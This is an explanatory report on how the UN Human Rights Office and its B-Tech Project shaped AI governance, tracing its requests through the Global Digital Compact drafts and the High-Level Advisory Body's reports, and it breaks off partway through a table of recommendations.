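# The UN Human Rights Office and its B-Tech Project in UN AI governance and the Global Digital Compact

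## What the UN Human Rights Office and B-Tech ask of AI governance

The UN Human Rights Office (OHCHR) is the part of the UN Secretariat that promotes and protects human rights. Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, has led it since 2022. The office monitors countries, advises governments and writes reports, often at the request of the Human Rights Council, a separate body of 47 states elected by the General Assembly. In 2019 the office started the B-Tech Project to work out what responsibilities technology companies have to the people their products affect. Since 2021 the office and B-Tech have consistently held that governments should govern artificial intelligence with existing human rights law. Three UN processes have since tested the influence of that position: the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation from September 2024; the Secretary-General's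 High-Level Advisory Body on AI; and the resolutions that led to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026.

The office, the Council and B-Tech have no power to bind states. The office recommends, B-Tech issues guidance, and a government that ignores a Council resolution faces political consequences at most. The office therefore depends on persuasion. Treaties do bind the states that ratify them, so the office mainly points to obligations that states took on long before AI systems were on sale.

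### The argument from existing law

OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), a report the Council had requested, sets out the office's case at length. It starts from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose article 17 protects privacy. Article 2 requires each state party to refrain from violating the Covenant's rights and to protect people against violations by others, including companies. Both duties apply whatever tool is used, so if a benefits office discriminates against an applicant, it makes no legal difference whether a clerk or a model produced the score.

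Under human rights law, a state may interfere with privacy only if a law authorizes it, the purpose is legitimate, and the means are necessary and proportionate, which includes choosing the least intrusive option. For example, OHCHR considers it disproportionate to demand biometric identification from welfare recipients without offering them an alternative.

The office therefore concludes that governments should apply existing law rather than bargain over new principles that might turn out weaker. In a 2022 report to the UN Human Rights Council, it complained that governments had responded to digital technology in a "reactive and ad hoc" way and had at times overlooked existing standards. There is also a defensive motive. Yuval Shany, a professor of international law, notes in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025) that many human rights advocates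 fear "rights inflation" and see legal and political risks in admitting that the law has gaps. High Commissioner Türk was still making the office's case in July 2026, when he called human rights law "a binding legal framework" and regulation guided by it the most obvious solution, according to the United Nations transcript *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*.

The premise that states have already accepted this law is only partly true. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. The United States ratified it but not the companion treaty on economic and social rights, which covers social security. Companies, which build most AI systems, are not parties to any of these treaties.

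### A worked example: buying a welfare score

The office's standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in June 2011. The principles are not a treaty, and they rest on three pillars: states must protect people from abuse by businesses, companies must respect human rights, and victims must have access to remedy. Companies apply them through human rights due diligence, the continuing process of finding, preventing, reducing and accounting for harm to people's rights. B-Tech explains how to apply the principles in the technology sector. According to the office's 2022 report to the Council, the project has published papers on each pillar and runs a group in which companies learn from one another. UN Today also lists a tool for investors and a workstream for Africa.

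Suppose a welfare agency wants to buy software that scores applicants for a benefit. As part of the state, the agency has all of the state's human rights duties, while the vendor has a company's responsibility to respect human rights.

Before signing a contract, the agency must establish that a law permits the scoring and that no less intrusive method would work as well. OHCHR advises that it should also assess the effects on claimants, especially people in poverty, people with disabilities and minorities, and consult the people the system may affect. It should demand information about accuracy and risks, and avoid any system that could do serious harm and that nobody can properly audit. If it cannot control the risks, it should not buy the system. The vendor must also do its own due diligence, looking for harm that it might cause, contribute to or be linked to through its customer.

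Once the software is running, both sides keep checking it. The agency tells applicants that an automated tool played a part in their decision, publishes its assessments, and keeps a person in charge wherever harm is likely. In the UN transcript, High Commissioner Türk asks for an identified person with the authority, competence, time and independence to alter or stop the system, so a caseworker with four minutes per file and no power to override the score would not qualify.

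If the software wrongly cuts off a family's income, the state owes them an effective remedy, through a court or another body. A vendor that caused or contributed to the harm must help put it right. The office explained to the UN Human Rights Council in 2022 that Guiding Principle 22 lets a company do this through its own complaints process or by taking part in someone else's.

Dutch authorities did something similar with a system for detecting welfare fraud. It combined data on employment, housing, education, benefits and health insurance that agencies had previously kept apart, and OHCHR reports that it targeted low-income and minority neighbourhoods. A Dutch court stopped it in 2020 for infringing the right to privacy. The case is the office's best example of how existing law can be used against an algorithm. But the ruling came from a national court applying the European Convention on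 Human Rights, and no UN body could have stopped the system.

Most governments fall far short of the standard in the example. In *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights applied the Guiding Principles to states and businesses that buy AI rather than build it. The group's members are independent experts who do not speak for the office. Their report drew on more than 75 written submissions. Sanchez-Graells, in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, quotes its finding that states are "largely procuring and deploying AI systems without adequate safeguards", including in social protection.

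### What the office wanted stopped in 2021

The 2021 report also contained the office's strongest demands. Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner, asked for legal requirements that grow stricter as the risk to human rights rises. She wanted priority given to policing, national security, criminal justice, social protection, employment, health care, education and finance. As the strictest measure, OHCHR wanted states to ban any AI application that "cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights law", wording that later appeared in UN resolutions.

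For other high-risk systems, the office proposed moratoriums, which a state can lift once adequate safeguards exist. It singled out remote biometric recognition in public spaces, such as cameras that identify passers-by by their faces. It asked states to suspend this use at least until the authorities could show that it complied with privacy standards and had no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. The office was also concerned that even a perfectly accurate system lets the state track who attends a protest, which may deter people from going.

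A ban in this form sets a test that somebody still has to apply. OHCHR gave two examples of what should fail it: social scoring by governments, and systems that sort people into groups on prohibited discriminatory grounds. It also said that using software to read emotions from faces lacks a solid scientific basis and endangers the right to a fair trial, but it did not list this among the things to ban. Two governments could both endorse the formula and still disagree about which systems it bans. This makes the formula easy to adopt, which matters when judging the significance of its later adoption.

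### Generative AI and the taxonomy of risks

The 2021 report dealt mainly with systems that classify, predict and identify. After ChatGPT's release, B-Tech extended the argument to systems that produce text and images. In September 2023 it declared that the development and regulation of generative AI "must be anchored in Human Rights". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished the statement as *B-Tech calls for rights-respecting governance and responsible business conduct surrounding artificial intelligence* (2023). Three papers followed in November after six months of research and consultation: one on responsible development, one on company practice, and a taxonomy of human rights risks.

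The UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) gives the main messages. Governments and companies should focus on harm to internationally agreed rights. Companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others base their products, should carry out thorough due diligence, because everyone further down the chain relies on it. States should use a "smart mix" of regulation, guidance, incentives and transparency requirements. The phrase comes from the Guiding Principles and leaves governments wide discretion over how much of the mix to make compulsory.

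The taxonomy sorts the risks under ten human rights. Iverna McGowan, an adviser at the office, explained the privacy entry in *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, an interview with UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. Developers train models on huge collections of text and images from the internet, some of it personal or sensitive, and the people concerned may never learn of it, let alone consent. Generative AI increases the scale of this old problem. On discrimination, another of the ten, McGowan worries that models absorb and repeat historic bias, and that people who do not know an AI system was used in a decision about them have no reason to challenge it.

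The taxonomy adds a shared list. It can show a developer who has thought only about offensive output that the training data raises a separate problem, under a separate right. McGowan, the office's own adviser, told UNRIC that various people working on the EU's AI Act have used the taxonomy. This suggests that they have read it, but does not yet show that it changed any rule.

In 2025 the office again reported to the Council about technology companies. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*, the office advised states to require due diligence throughout an AI system's life, companies to set up effective complaints procedures, and investors to favour firms that respect rights. The office also drew attention to the often exploitative conditions of workers who label data for AI.

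### Shany's verdict and the 2026 report on state duties

Many documents existed by November 2025, but Shany, writing at Oxford that month, found that the high expectations of UN human rights institutions in AI governance "remain largely unmet", and listed B-Tech among the initiatives that had not produced a detailed, broadly supported roadmap. In Shany's assessment, most international texts either state only general principles or set out technical regulation that does not use the language of universal rights.

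Shany's remedy is an "international AI bill of human rights" built on seven principles, which states and others would develop informally at first. The office prefers to interpret existing norms, and the two disagree about how far those norms can extend. Shany accepts that the rights to equality and privacy already govern AI, but warns against applying them to problems that their drafters never had in mind, such as decisions that nobody can explain. The office's next report is the best evidence so far of what interpretation can achieve.

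The UN Human Rights Council requested that report in resolution 59/11, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), which it adopted without a vote. The office published the report on 18 June 2026. Earlier work had mostly used the Guiding Principles to set out what companies should do. Juan García Salamanca explains in *State Obligations in the Digital Age* that in the new report the office treats due diligence as a duty of states themselves, rooted in general international law. That duty goes back to the Trail Smelter arbitration, over fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged farmland in the United States, and to the Corfu Channel case, over mines in Albanian waters that Albania must have known about.

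Under those cases, a state is responsible for harm that it knew of or ought to have known of. Researchers have documented biased and erroneous AI decisions for years, so a government that deploys a scoring system today cannot claim that such harm was unforeseeable. The office also applies the precautionary principle, under which a state that cannot adequately assess or reduce the risk in a sensitive area may have to refrain from using the system at all. García Salamanca reads this as shifting the burden of proof, so that the state must show a system is safe before an injured person has to show that it is not.

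Several of the practical demands that apply to the welfare agency date from 2021, when the office asked for public registers of sensitive AI systems, external audits and procurement rules that require auditability. The 2026 demands are firmer. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* lists public registries for AI in the public sector, published impact assessments, a right to contest AI-assisted decisions and have a human review them, and supervisors who can order independent audits of high-risk systems. On procurement, the office found that many countries require impact assessments from public authorities in general but set no binding standard for buying privately built AI, and it wants the safeguards written into the contract.

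The clearest extension of the 2021 report, which mentioned autonomous weapons only in passing, is to military use. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* now lists military applications with policing, border management and welfare as areas where states should refrain from deploying AI, or prohibit its deployment, if they cannot effectively reduce the risks.

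This partly provides the middle level that Shany found missing, but it does little about enforcement. García Salamanca points out that the office proposes no binding compliance mechanism for states that lack the will or technical capacity to assess risks, and that it ends by suggesting these states use its advisory service. The office could have asked states to create such a mechanism, although it could not have created one itself.

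### What an engineer can do with a right

The person who builds the welfare score also needs to know how large a gap in error rates between two groups of applicants counts as discrimination. Human rights law requires a justification for unequal treatment but sets no numerical threshold. In its guides to generative AI, BSR, a network that advises companies on responsible business, wrote that practitioners should apply human rights standards but conceded that the field "has lacked guidance about how to do this in practice".

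Türk's public reply addresses a related objection, that regulation stifles innovation. The High Commissioner told the Global Dialogue that nobody regards safety standards for medicines, cars or aircraft as obstacles to progress, and that these standards are why people trust those products. The comparison works well against people who want no rules, but it also exposes a weakness, because designers of welfare scores have no equivalent to the certified load limits that aircraft engineers work to.

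On 8 July 2026 B-Tech and BSR launched a joint workstream on AI product design, covering products that companies adapt from foundation models. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes two aims: due diligence tools for product teams, and help for civil society groups that want to influence product design. Participants asked for human rights requirements in the technical specifications that engineers already follow. They also wanted developers to treat representative training and evaluation data as a condition of scientific validity. The second request shows how a team might turn a right into something it can measure. For example, it can test whether its evaluation data include enough disabled applicants to reveal a higher error rate for them, even if the law sets no tolerable rate.

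B-Tech plans to release a practical guide in early 2027, so its reply is still largely a promise. A single specification may not be enough either. *Human Rights at the drawing board*, from the policy institute Research ICT Africa, reports that the institute's head, Pria Chetty, warned at the launch that a product can meet every rule in the country where it was made and still fail people elsewhere. A welfare score that a vendor tested on claimants in one country would need to be tested again on claimants in another.

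## The Global Digital Compact: what the office asked for and what states adopted

Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Digital Compact in his September 2021 report, *Our Common Agenda*. Governments, companies and civil society groups submitted their views during 2023. The co-facilitators, the diplomats who led the negotiations, published the first full text, or zero draft, on 1 April 2024, according to Privacy International's *Comments on the Zero Draft of the UN Global Digital Compact*. It had gone through three revisions by mid-July. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, reports that more than ten states objected to late versions. Member states still adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider declaration on international cooperation.

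The Compact is not binding, but its drafting history is useful for measuring the office's influence. The office put its requests in writing a year before the zero draft, and the drafts are public, so readers can see what became of each request.

### The submission of April 2023

The UN had asked for views under a list of themes, such as connectivity, data protection and AI, with human rights as one of them. In its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), OHCHR objected to this layout. It wanted human rights to be the framework for the whole Compact, and it went through the themes one by one to show which existing standards applied to each. The practical worry was that if rights had their own chapter, the people negotiating the AI chapter could treat them as somebody else's subject.

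The office added that starting from existing law would make it easier for states to agree. That looks optimistic in hindsight, because governments spent part of the negotiations bargaining over how to refer to that law.

Almost the entire AI section came from the office's 2021 report to the Human Rights Council, and nearly every item cites that report by its document number. The section repeated the report's calls for bans, moratoriums, effective remedies, and independent oversight by some combination of regulators, courts and parliaments. The office did not mention generative AI, although ChatGPT had been released about five months earlier.

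Other parts of the submission drew on newer reports. The office asked states to make human rights due diligence compulsory for technology companies and to remove barriers that keep victims from suing them. It also called for a moratorium on the sale and use of hacking tools and other surveillance systems until safeguards exist. On encryption, it said authorities should access private messages only case by case, with permission from an independent judicial body, when investigating or preventing serious crimes or threats. A footnote named B-Tech as the source of guidance on the Guiding Principles.

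The submission lists dozens of commitments without ranking them, so a negotiator who had time for only a few would have had to guess which ones the office cared about most.

### Five items, from first draft to final text

The table traces four of these requests, and one proposal that was not in the office's submission, through two drafts to the adopted Compact. The zero draft is the version reproduced with commentary in Teleanu's *Global Digital Compact*. The July text, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), was a draft "under silence procedure", meaning it would stand unless a government objected by a deadline. Numbers refer to paragraphs of the drafts.

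| Item | Zero draft, April 2024 | Rev.3, July 2024 | Result in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights law as the anchor of the whole text | 7(c): a principle for all digital cooperation | 8(c): the same principle; 51 applies human rights law to AI | Adopted |
| Bans or moratoriums on AI uses | None | None | Absent |
| Compulsory due diligence for technology companies | 23(a): a call on companies to do it | 25(a): a call on companies to do it | Softened |
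| Limits on surveillance and protection for encryption | 28(d): laws should match norms on privacy, expression and due process | 30(d): laws should comply with international law | Softened |
| An advisory service on digital human rights (the Secretary-General's proposal) | 22: a request for a plan to establish it | 24: an acknowledgement of the office's efforts | Softened |

The first row shows the office's clearest success. The Compact's human rights principle covers economic and social rights as well as civil and political ones, online and offline. The wording on AI became stronger during the talks. The zero draft treated respect for human rights as a feature of the AI systems that international cooperation would help others deliver. In Rev.1, the May text in Teleanu's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), states themselves committed to harness AI's benefits and reduce its risks with full respect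 for human rights law.

The compact's reaffirmation of human rights law is poor evidence of the office's influence, because many others wanted it too. Guterres proposed in 2023 to make human rights the foundation of the digital future, and the campaign group Global Partners Digital (2024) welcomed the zero draft's inclusion of human rights as a cross-cutting principle. Governments also give up little by reaffirming law they have already accepted. The office got about half of what it wanted on the layout. By July, human rights law was one of thirteen principles for the whole text, and human rights had their own heading under one of the five objectives.

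Bans on AI would have been much better evidence, since they were specific and contentious. Neither the zero draft nor Rev.3 includes them, so there is no sign that governments removed them. Their absence is odd, because the General Assembly had accepted similar wording in a resolution on AI in March 2024. The co-facilitators were also willing to name a practice that states should give up. The zero draft committed governments to refrain from Internet shutdowns, which the office had also requested, and that commitment stayed in the adopted text.

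The office had asked governments to pass laws on due diligence, but they appealed to companies instead. Rev.1 called on companies to "respect and apply human rights law and principles". The June revision, United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dropped the word "law" from that sentence, and later versions did not restore it. There is a respectable legal argument for the deletion, since companies are not parties to the treaties. States could still have promised to make due diligence compulsory, but the nearest they came was a commitment to establish safeguards against harm, "including through human rights due diligence". Governments could differ on whether this was a promise to legislate or to check their own systems.

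The office made its biggest gain in the same sentence. The zero draft had included only "appropriate safeguards". Rev.1 added due diligence, and the June revision added effective oversight and remedy mechanisms, which brought the text closer to what the office had asked for in 2023. But the negotiators left out the word "independent", so a ministry can describe its own complaints desk as oversight.

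The wording on surveillance became less specific. Under the zero draft, laws on surveillance and encryption were to be consistent with international norms on privacy, freedom of expression, due process, access to information and recourse. From May onwards, they had only to comply with international law. The shorter wording is firmer in one respect, because law is binding and norms may not be, but it leaves each government to decide which law is relevant and what that law requires. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation reports that civil society groups condemned the lack of any explicit reference to legality, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality in connection with mass state surveillance. The negotiators knew these tests, since Rev.3 applied most of them to restrictions on Internet access.

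Global Partners Digital had also suggested that the Compact protect encryption by reusing the wording on encryption, pseudonymity and anonymity that the Human Rights Council agreed in 2023. Negotiators did not take up the suggestion. This case shows a limit of the office's strategy, which relies on carrying agreed language from one UN text to the next. Wording accepted by the Council's 47 member states may not be accepted in a negotiation among 193.

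### The advisory service

The service is the only new function that the Compact associates with the office, and the office's submission did not ask for it. The idea appeared in a May 2023 UN policy brief on the Compact, in which Guterres wanted member states to commit to a "digital human rights advisory mechanism" facilitated by the office. The mechanism would give practical guidance, show examples of good practice and bring people together to work on legislative problems. The office is part of the Secretariat, which Guterres heads, so its staff may well have suggested the idea, but the submission does not show that they did.

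For example, a justice ministry drafting a law on facial recognition could ask the service whether the draft meets the tests of necessity and proportionality before parliament votes on it. Most governments have few specialists in both human rights law and machine learning, so this help could be more useful to them than another report.

The commitment shrank between drafts. In the zero draft, states asked the Secretary-General to propose establishing a "UN Digital Human Rights Advisory Service", for the General Assembly to consider at its next session. The Assembly's review mattered because it controls the regular budget, to which every member state contributes. Rev.1 removed that review, and states instead supported the Secretary-General's call for a service within the office, to run on voluntary resources, which in practice means donations.

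The June revision was less supportive still. States would "take note" of the office's efforts, a phrase that in UN usage expresses neither approval nor disapproval, and the service would have to operate "within existing resources". Two weeks later, Rev.3 changed "take note" to "acknowledge" and allowed both existing and voluntary resources. It also replaced the service's official name with "advisory service" and dropped the reference to establishing it.

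In the Compact's final wording, quoted on the United Nations' *Objective 3.2* page, states acknowledge the office's ongoing efforts to provide advice "upon request and within existing mandate and with voluntary resources". Keeping the advice within the existing mandate gives the office no new authority. The text no longer mentions existing resources, so donors are the only source of money the Compact names for the service.

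In a joint brief published by ECNL (2024), a European centre for non-profit law, civil society groups had already regretted in July 2024 that the paragraph had become weaker and warned that the office's work on technology might "gather dust on the shelf". The zero draft already contained the words "upon request", which critics sometimes count among the concessions, and it is hard to see how an office without powers could advise a government that had not asked. The real losses were the Assembly's decision on a proposal, the formal status that might have come with it, and any claim on the regular budget.

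As of January 2026, the UN's tracking page listed one milestone as completed and a second as in progress. The completed one was a side event with the United Kingdom and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. For 2025, the office planned to prepare fundraising materials and expand pilot advice on "a narrow range" of topics. It hoped to expand more broadly in 2026 if it could raise the money. The page doesn't give the service's budget, its staff numbers, or the number of governments it has advised.

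Money for this service will be hard to find. In 2025 the office asked donors for $500 million and received $257.8 million, according to the news agency IPS. It also received $191.5 million of its approved regular budget of $246 million, and for 2026 the Assembly approved $224.3 million. In a United Nations transcript from 2026, the office projected a funding shortfall of $50 million compared with the year before. These figures cover all of the office's work, so the donations that could pay for advising a ministry on facial recognition are also needed in Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine, which will probably take priority. The office's 2026 report on state duties nevertheless pointed governments without technical capacity to the service.

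### Development first, and the rights nobody named

Some of the resistance to the office's language came from people who did not object to the rights themselves. *Why (Not) Talk About Human Rights?* (2025), a study in international relations, examined 174 documents that fed into the Compact from governments, companies, civil society, academics and the technical community, the engineers and organizations that keep the Internet running. The study used qualitative content analysis to identify which rights each document dealt with, whether or not it named them, and network analysis to show which rights tended to occur together. It also used topic modelling, in which software finds groups of words that recur across many documents.

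Unexpectedly, many contributors, including those from the technical community, paid more attention to economic, social and cultural rights than to civil and political ones, but they did so implicitly, avoiding the term "human rights". For instance, a submission about affordable broadband for rural schools concerns the right to education even if it never mentions rights.

This gives the office more potential allies than a search for the phrase "human rights" would suggest. But a state that denies children an education breaks a treaty, if it has ratified one that guarantees that right, and a UN committee can question it about the breach. Missing a target for school connections does not in itself break a treaty. Contributors who leave out the word "rights" therefore also leave out the legal obligation, which is the part the office most wants to keep. The study measures what contributors wrote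 about, so it cannot show which documents influenced the negotiators.

Many developing countries put connection and investment first. According to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, Uganda spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, in the consultations on the zero draft, and Bangladesh supported the group's position. According to the Compact's drafts, 2.6 billion people still had no Internet connection, and detailed rules for chatbots do little for people who cannot get online. The first two of the Compact's five objectives accordingly deal with digital divides and the digital economy, and from May 2024 the human rights principle included the right to development.

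The argument is weaker as a reason to postpone safeguards. A welfare agency can score a family that has never been online, and that family will find it especially hard to discover why if the score is wrong. Countries can also put development first without asking less of companies. *Will the Global Digital Compact ensure an equitable future for Developing Countries* (2025), published by the South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, criticizes the Compact for doing too little about structural inequality and accountability. It calls for a legally binding instrument on business, which goes further than the voluntary appeal that states adopted. It also ties digital inclusion to energy, education and health care.

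Russia raised a different objection, over sovereignty. At the opening of the summit, it proposed an amendment to the Pact stressing that the UN system should not intervene in essentially domestic matters. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria sponsored the amendment, but the Assembly declined to consider it. If it had passed, governments could have cited it against the UN Human Rights Office, whose job includes criticizing how they treat people at home.

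The technical community feared a different kind of interference, that a UN body or a group of governments would take charge of the separate networks and voluntary technical standards through which the Internet works. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the Internet's development, asked for the words "open", "global" and "interoperable" in its *Global Digital Compact — Zero Draft Matrix* (2024). It argued that these describe a single decentralized Internet "not subject to top-down control", whereas governments could interpret "free" or "secure" in many ways. By June the paragraph describing the Internet used all three words, though the May draft had already used them elsewhere. In its later *Global Digital Compact News Update*, the society called Rev.3 a good compromise on Internet governance, with one complaint, that financial support for the Internet Governance Forum had become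 voluntary.

The office's submission also asked states to preserve the decentralized model in which governments, companies, engineers and civil society share decisions. The outcome again matched the office's request, but the office cannot claim it as its own, because the engineers, an organized community with technical authority, were asking for the same thing.

Civil society groups thought the rights language was too weak. A joint statement in ARTICLE 19's *UN: Global Digital Compact must build a truly collaborative digital future* welcomed the application of human rights law to digital technology and asked for more concrete commitments. Judging by the drafts, their criticism seems about right. States readily accepted the framework but used vaguer language wherever it would have required them to give up a surveillance power, regulate a company or pay for a service.

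### Using the Compact after 2024

The office made its case in the 2025 review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital development that began in 2003. In a speech on 7 July, *Our rights are a blueprint to help manage rapidly evolving technologies* (2025), Türk presented human rights as a guide to managing technological change. Switzerland praised a draft outcome of the review for including many of the Compact's priorities and asked negotiators to keep the draft's strong human rights language and references to the office.

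Türk has also cited the Compact in a speech to national human rights institutions, the public bodies that monitor rights inside their own countries. According to Digital Watch's summary, *UN commissioner calls for human rights-centred digital governance at GANHRI conference*, he also called for mandatory human rights due diligence for AI. His office had requested this for the Compact, but states adopted an appeal to companies instead.

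## The High-Level Advisory Body and "Governing AI for Humanity"

While diplomats negotiated the Compact, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts, was working out what the UN should do about AI. Guterres had proposed the body in 2020 and formed it in October 2023, as generative AI was spreading. The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'* reports that, at the launch of the body's final report, he gave risks to human rights and the concentration of power in a few countries and companies as reasons for creating it. The experts did not need 193 governments to agree on every line, which probably gave them more freedom than the Compact's negotiators to adopt the office's requests. They did adopt human rights law as a guiding principle, but their recommendations rarely turned that principle into a duty or a test.

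### Members, secretariat and consultations

The terms of reference, annexed to the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), provided for 38 members from government, business, civil society and academia, plus a secretary. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, who was a Spanish government official for AI when the body began its work, and James Manyika of Google. Other members included Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, Mira Murati (then at OpenAI) and Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital rights lawyer. The list of members included no official from the UN Human Rights Office.

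Guterres chose the members from government nominations and a public call. They served in a personal capacity, so Crampton's agreement did not commit Microsoft. Both reports represent a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point.

The Advisory Body's secretariat depended on donations and was based in the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, Amandeep Singh Gill. The staff who supported the drafting therefore worked in a different part of the UN Secretariat from the human rights office.

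The members met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore. After the interim report of December 2023, they received more than 250 written submissions and held over 40 meetings with governments, UN entities and others. More than 500 experts took part in "deep dives" on particular subjects. Peace and security had three of these sessions, and agriculture and technical standards had two each. Human rights shared one session, the last in the series, with democracy and the rule of law on 24 May 2024.

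The secretariat also surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries that month. Most were concerned or very concerned about human rights violations, and 65 percent about harmful uses by states, such as mass surveillance.

### How the office's views could have reached the members

B-Tech issued its statement on generative AI in September 2023, the month before Guterres formed the Advisory Body. In extracts republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, B-Tech asked regulators to cover the whole value chain, from suppliers to final uses, and to back their rules with enforcement and easy access to remedy. It cited human rights assessments of products at Google and Microsoft. Manyika and Crampton may have known such work through their employers, but there is no evidence that they brought B-Tech's ideas into the discussions.

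On 30 November 2023, B-Tech held a full-day summit on generative AI in Geneva. It took place alongside the UN's annual forum on business and human rights, according to the Geneva Internet Platform's *UN B-Tech Generative AI Summit*. Governments, companies, investors, academics and civil society groups attended. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Joins Panel on Applying Human Rights to Gen AI* (2024) reports that Türk opened the meeting by saying that most AI policy initiatives were inconsistent and often gave human rights too little emphasis.

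Türk also said that the Guiding Principles and the OECD's guidelines for business might not be enough on their own, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN High Commissioner Urges Global Collaboration for Human Rights-Centric Governance*. He called for legal and multilateral frameworks anchored in human rights norms. His call was relevant to the Advisory Body, which was within weeks of publishing its interim report. But none of these accounts of the summit mentions the Advisory Body, and the programme was mainly about how companies should conduct due diligence.

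A written submission would be better evidence of contact, but neither the office nor B-Tech appears to have published one. Other organizations did, including the Australian Human Rights Commission, whose *Centring Human Rights in AI Global Governance* is dated 2 October 2023. ECNL's *Our vision for global AI governance* answered a call for papers that the Tech Envoy had issued while setting up the Advisory Body. The secretariat also sought comments on the interim report from other international organizations, including the OECD (2024). The human rights office may not have needed to make a public submission, since it could speak to colleagues inside the UN. The final report mentions regular consultations with UN entities, but not what each entity asked for.

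Two documented links are more modest. In February 2024 the UN's coordinating board asked 57 UN entities about their documents on AI governance, and the office was among the 44 that replied. A white paper based on the survey supplied the final report's chart of UN instruments, which lists five human rights treaties under the office's name.

The other link is a citation in the final report. The UN AI Advisory Body refers to the office's 2023 study of technical standards when it observes that standard-setters do not adequately integrate human rights. The point is narrow, but a citation is much better evidence of influence than similar wording.

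### The fifth principle

The *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) proposed five principles for new AI institutions. The first four called for inclusive governance, governance in the public interest, attention to data, and cooperation among many kinds of participants. The fifth would base AI governance on the UN Charter, human rights law and other existing state commitments, such as the UN's development goals. The two paragraphs explaining the fifth principle are mostly about why the UN is well placed to help, and they give governments no way to tell whether they have broken it.

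Elsewhere, the interim report was more specific. It suggested wider use of human rights impact assessments by public and private developers, perhaps through an international agreement. It also suggested that states might report on AI much as they do under the Universal Periodic Review, in which the Human Rights Council examines each country's record in turn. On police use of AI, it noted that many jurisdictions considered real-time biometric surveillance an unacceptable risk that violated the right to privacy. The office had raised a similar concern in 2021, but the report attributed the judgment to those jurisdictions.

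None of the final recommendations included the impact assessments or the periodic reporting. The passage on policing is also milder in the final report, where law enforcement and border uses "raise concerns" about surveillance, due process and accountability. The members still wanted clear red lines around unlawful uses, but the example they gave was a weapon that selects and attacks targets autonomously.

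According to the final report, the fifth principle received the strongest support of the five from governments, companies, civil society, academics and the technical community. The members concluded that human rights must be at the centre of AI governance and that this commitment applied to every recommendation. Because its support was so wide, the principle is poor evidence of the office's influence, as is the similar commitment in the Compact.

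### Who is harmed, or which right

B-Tech's taxonomy sorts AI risks by the right at stake, whereas the Advisory Body sorted them by who or what is vulnerable. Its final report groups them into risks to individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment.

Suppose a model gives disabled applicants for a benefit worse scores than others with the same needs. B-Tech's approach classifies this under discrimination, which raises the legal question of whether the agency can justify the difference. The same harm fits several categories in the Advisory Body's list, which puts discrimination and equal treatment under the dignity of individuals, unfair treatment of groups under politics and society, and unequal economic opportunities under the economy.

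The UN AI Advisory Body argued that its approach directs attention to who is at risk and who should be accountable. The approach also covers problems that are hard to describe as violations of one person's rights, such as dependence on foreign technology or concentrated economic power. But listing a group as vulnerable does not identify who has a legal duty. An agency and its vendor could agree that disabled people are vulnerable and still dispute who has to fix the model. B-Tech's method is therefore more useful to someone seeking a remedy.

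### Responses to the interim report

Several civil society groups wanted more emphasis on rights. The Association for Progressive Communications, an international digital rights network, wrote that human rights should be at the centre of any improvements. IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, asked that the final report emphasize a rights-based approach.

Derechos Digitales (2024), a Latin American digital rights group, argued that some countries enjoy AI's applications while others bear the electronic waste, predatory mining that sometimes involves child labour, and precarious work such as data labelling. It wanted the Advisory Body's members to consider taxation, competition policy and certification. The final report calls for decent working conditions in data labelling but leaves competition policy to national and regional authorities.

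The United States agreed that UN work on AI should rest on established human rights frameworks, but in comments appended to an online edition of the interim report, it called any new panel, fund or process premature and preferred to strengthen existing agencies. It doubted that a scientific panel could repeat the success of the UN's climate panel, because AI researchers disagreed even about what counts as evidence and the panel would therefore reflect the intuitions of whichever experts the UN picked.

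Strengthening existing agencies might have helped the human rights office, which was short of money. But the American examples were the UN's food and weather agencies, and the comments did not mention the office.

The US government also wanted the final report to reflect the General Assembly's AI resolution of March 2024, which took more than 40 hours to negotiate and had over 120 co-sponsors. There is a good case for building on what states with different views of rights can accept. The UN AI Advisory Body found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, and only seven countries had joined them all. A report built around prohibitions might have driven some governments away before any talks began. The Advisory Body thought that states' interests differed too much for global governance of every aspect of AI to be possible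 or desirable, but that regular talks could eventually produce new norms.

This doesn't explain why the seven recommendations omit the office's call to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law. The members could, with little diplomatic risk, have taken similar wording from the March resolution, which the final report cites in its discussion of the fifth principle.

### The seven recommendations

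The table separates what each recommendation would require or promote from the role that the surrounding text suggests for the office.

| Recommendation | Human rights in its mandate | Role suggested for the office |
|---|---|---|
| 1. International scientific panel | None; the explanation calls human rights law a "compass" for defining risks | None named |
| 2. Policy dialogue on AI governance | Sharing practices that further all human rights | Possible contributor on accountability |
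| 3. AI standards exchange | None | Participant, with other UN bodies |
| 4. Capacity development network | Training officials in governance that furthers all human rights | None named |
| 5. Global fund for AI | None | None named |
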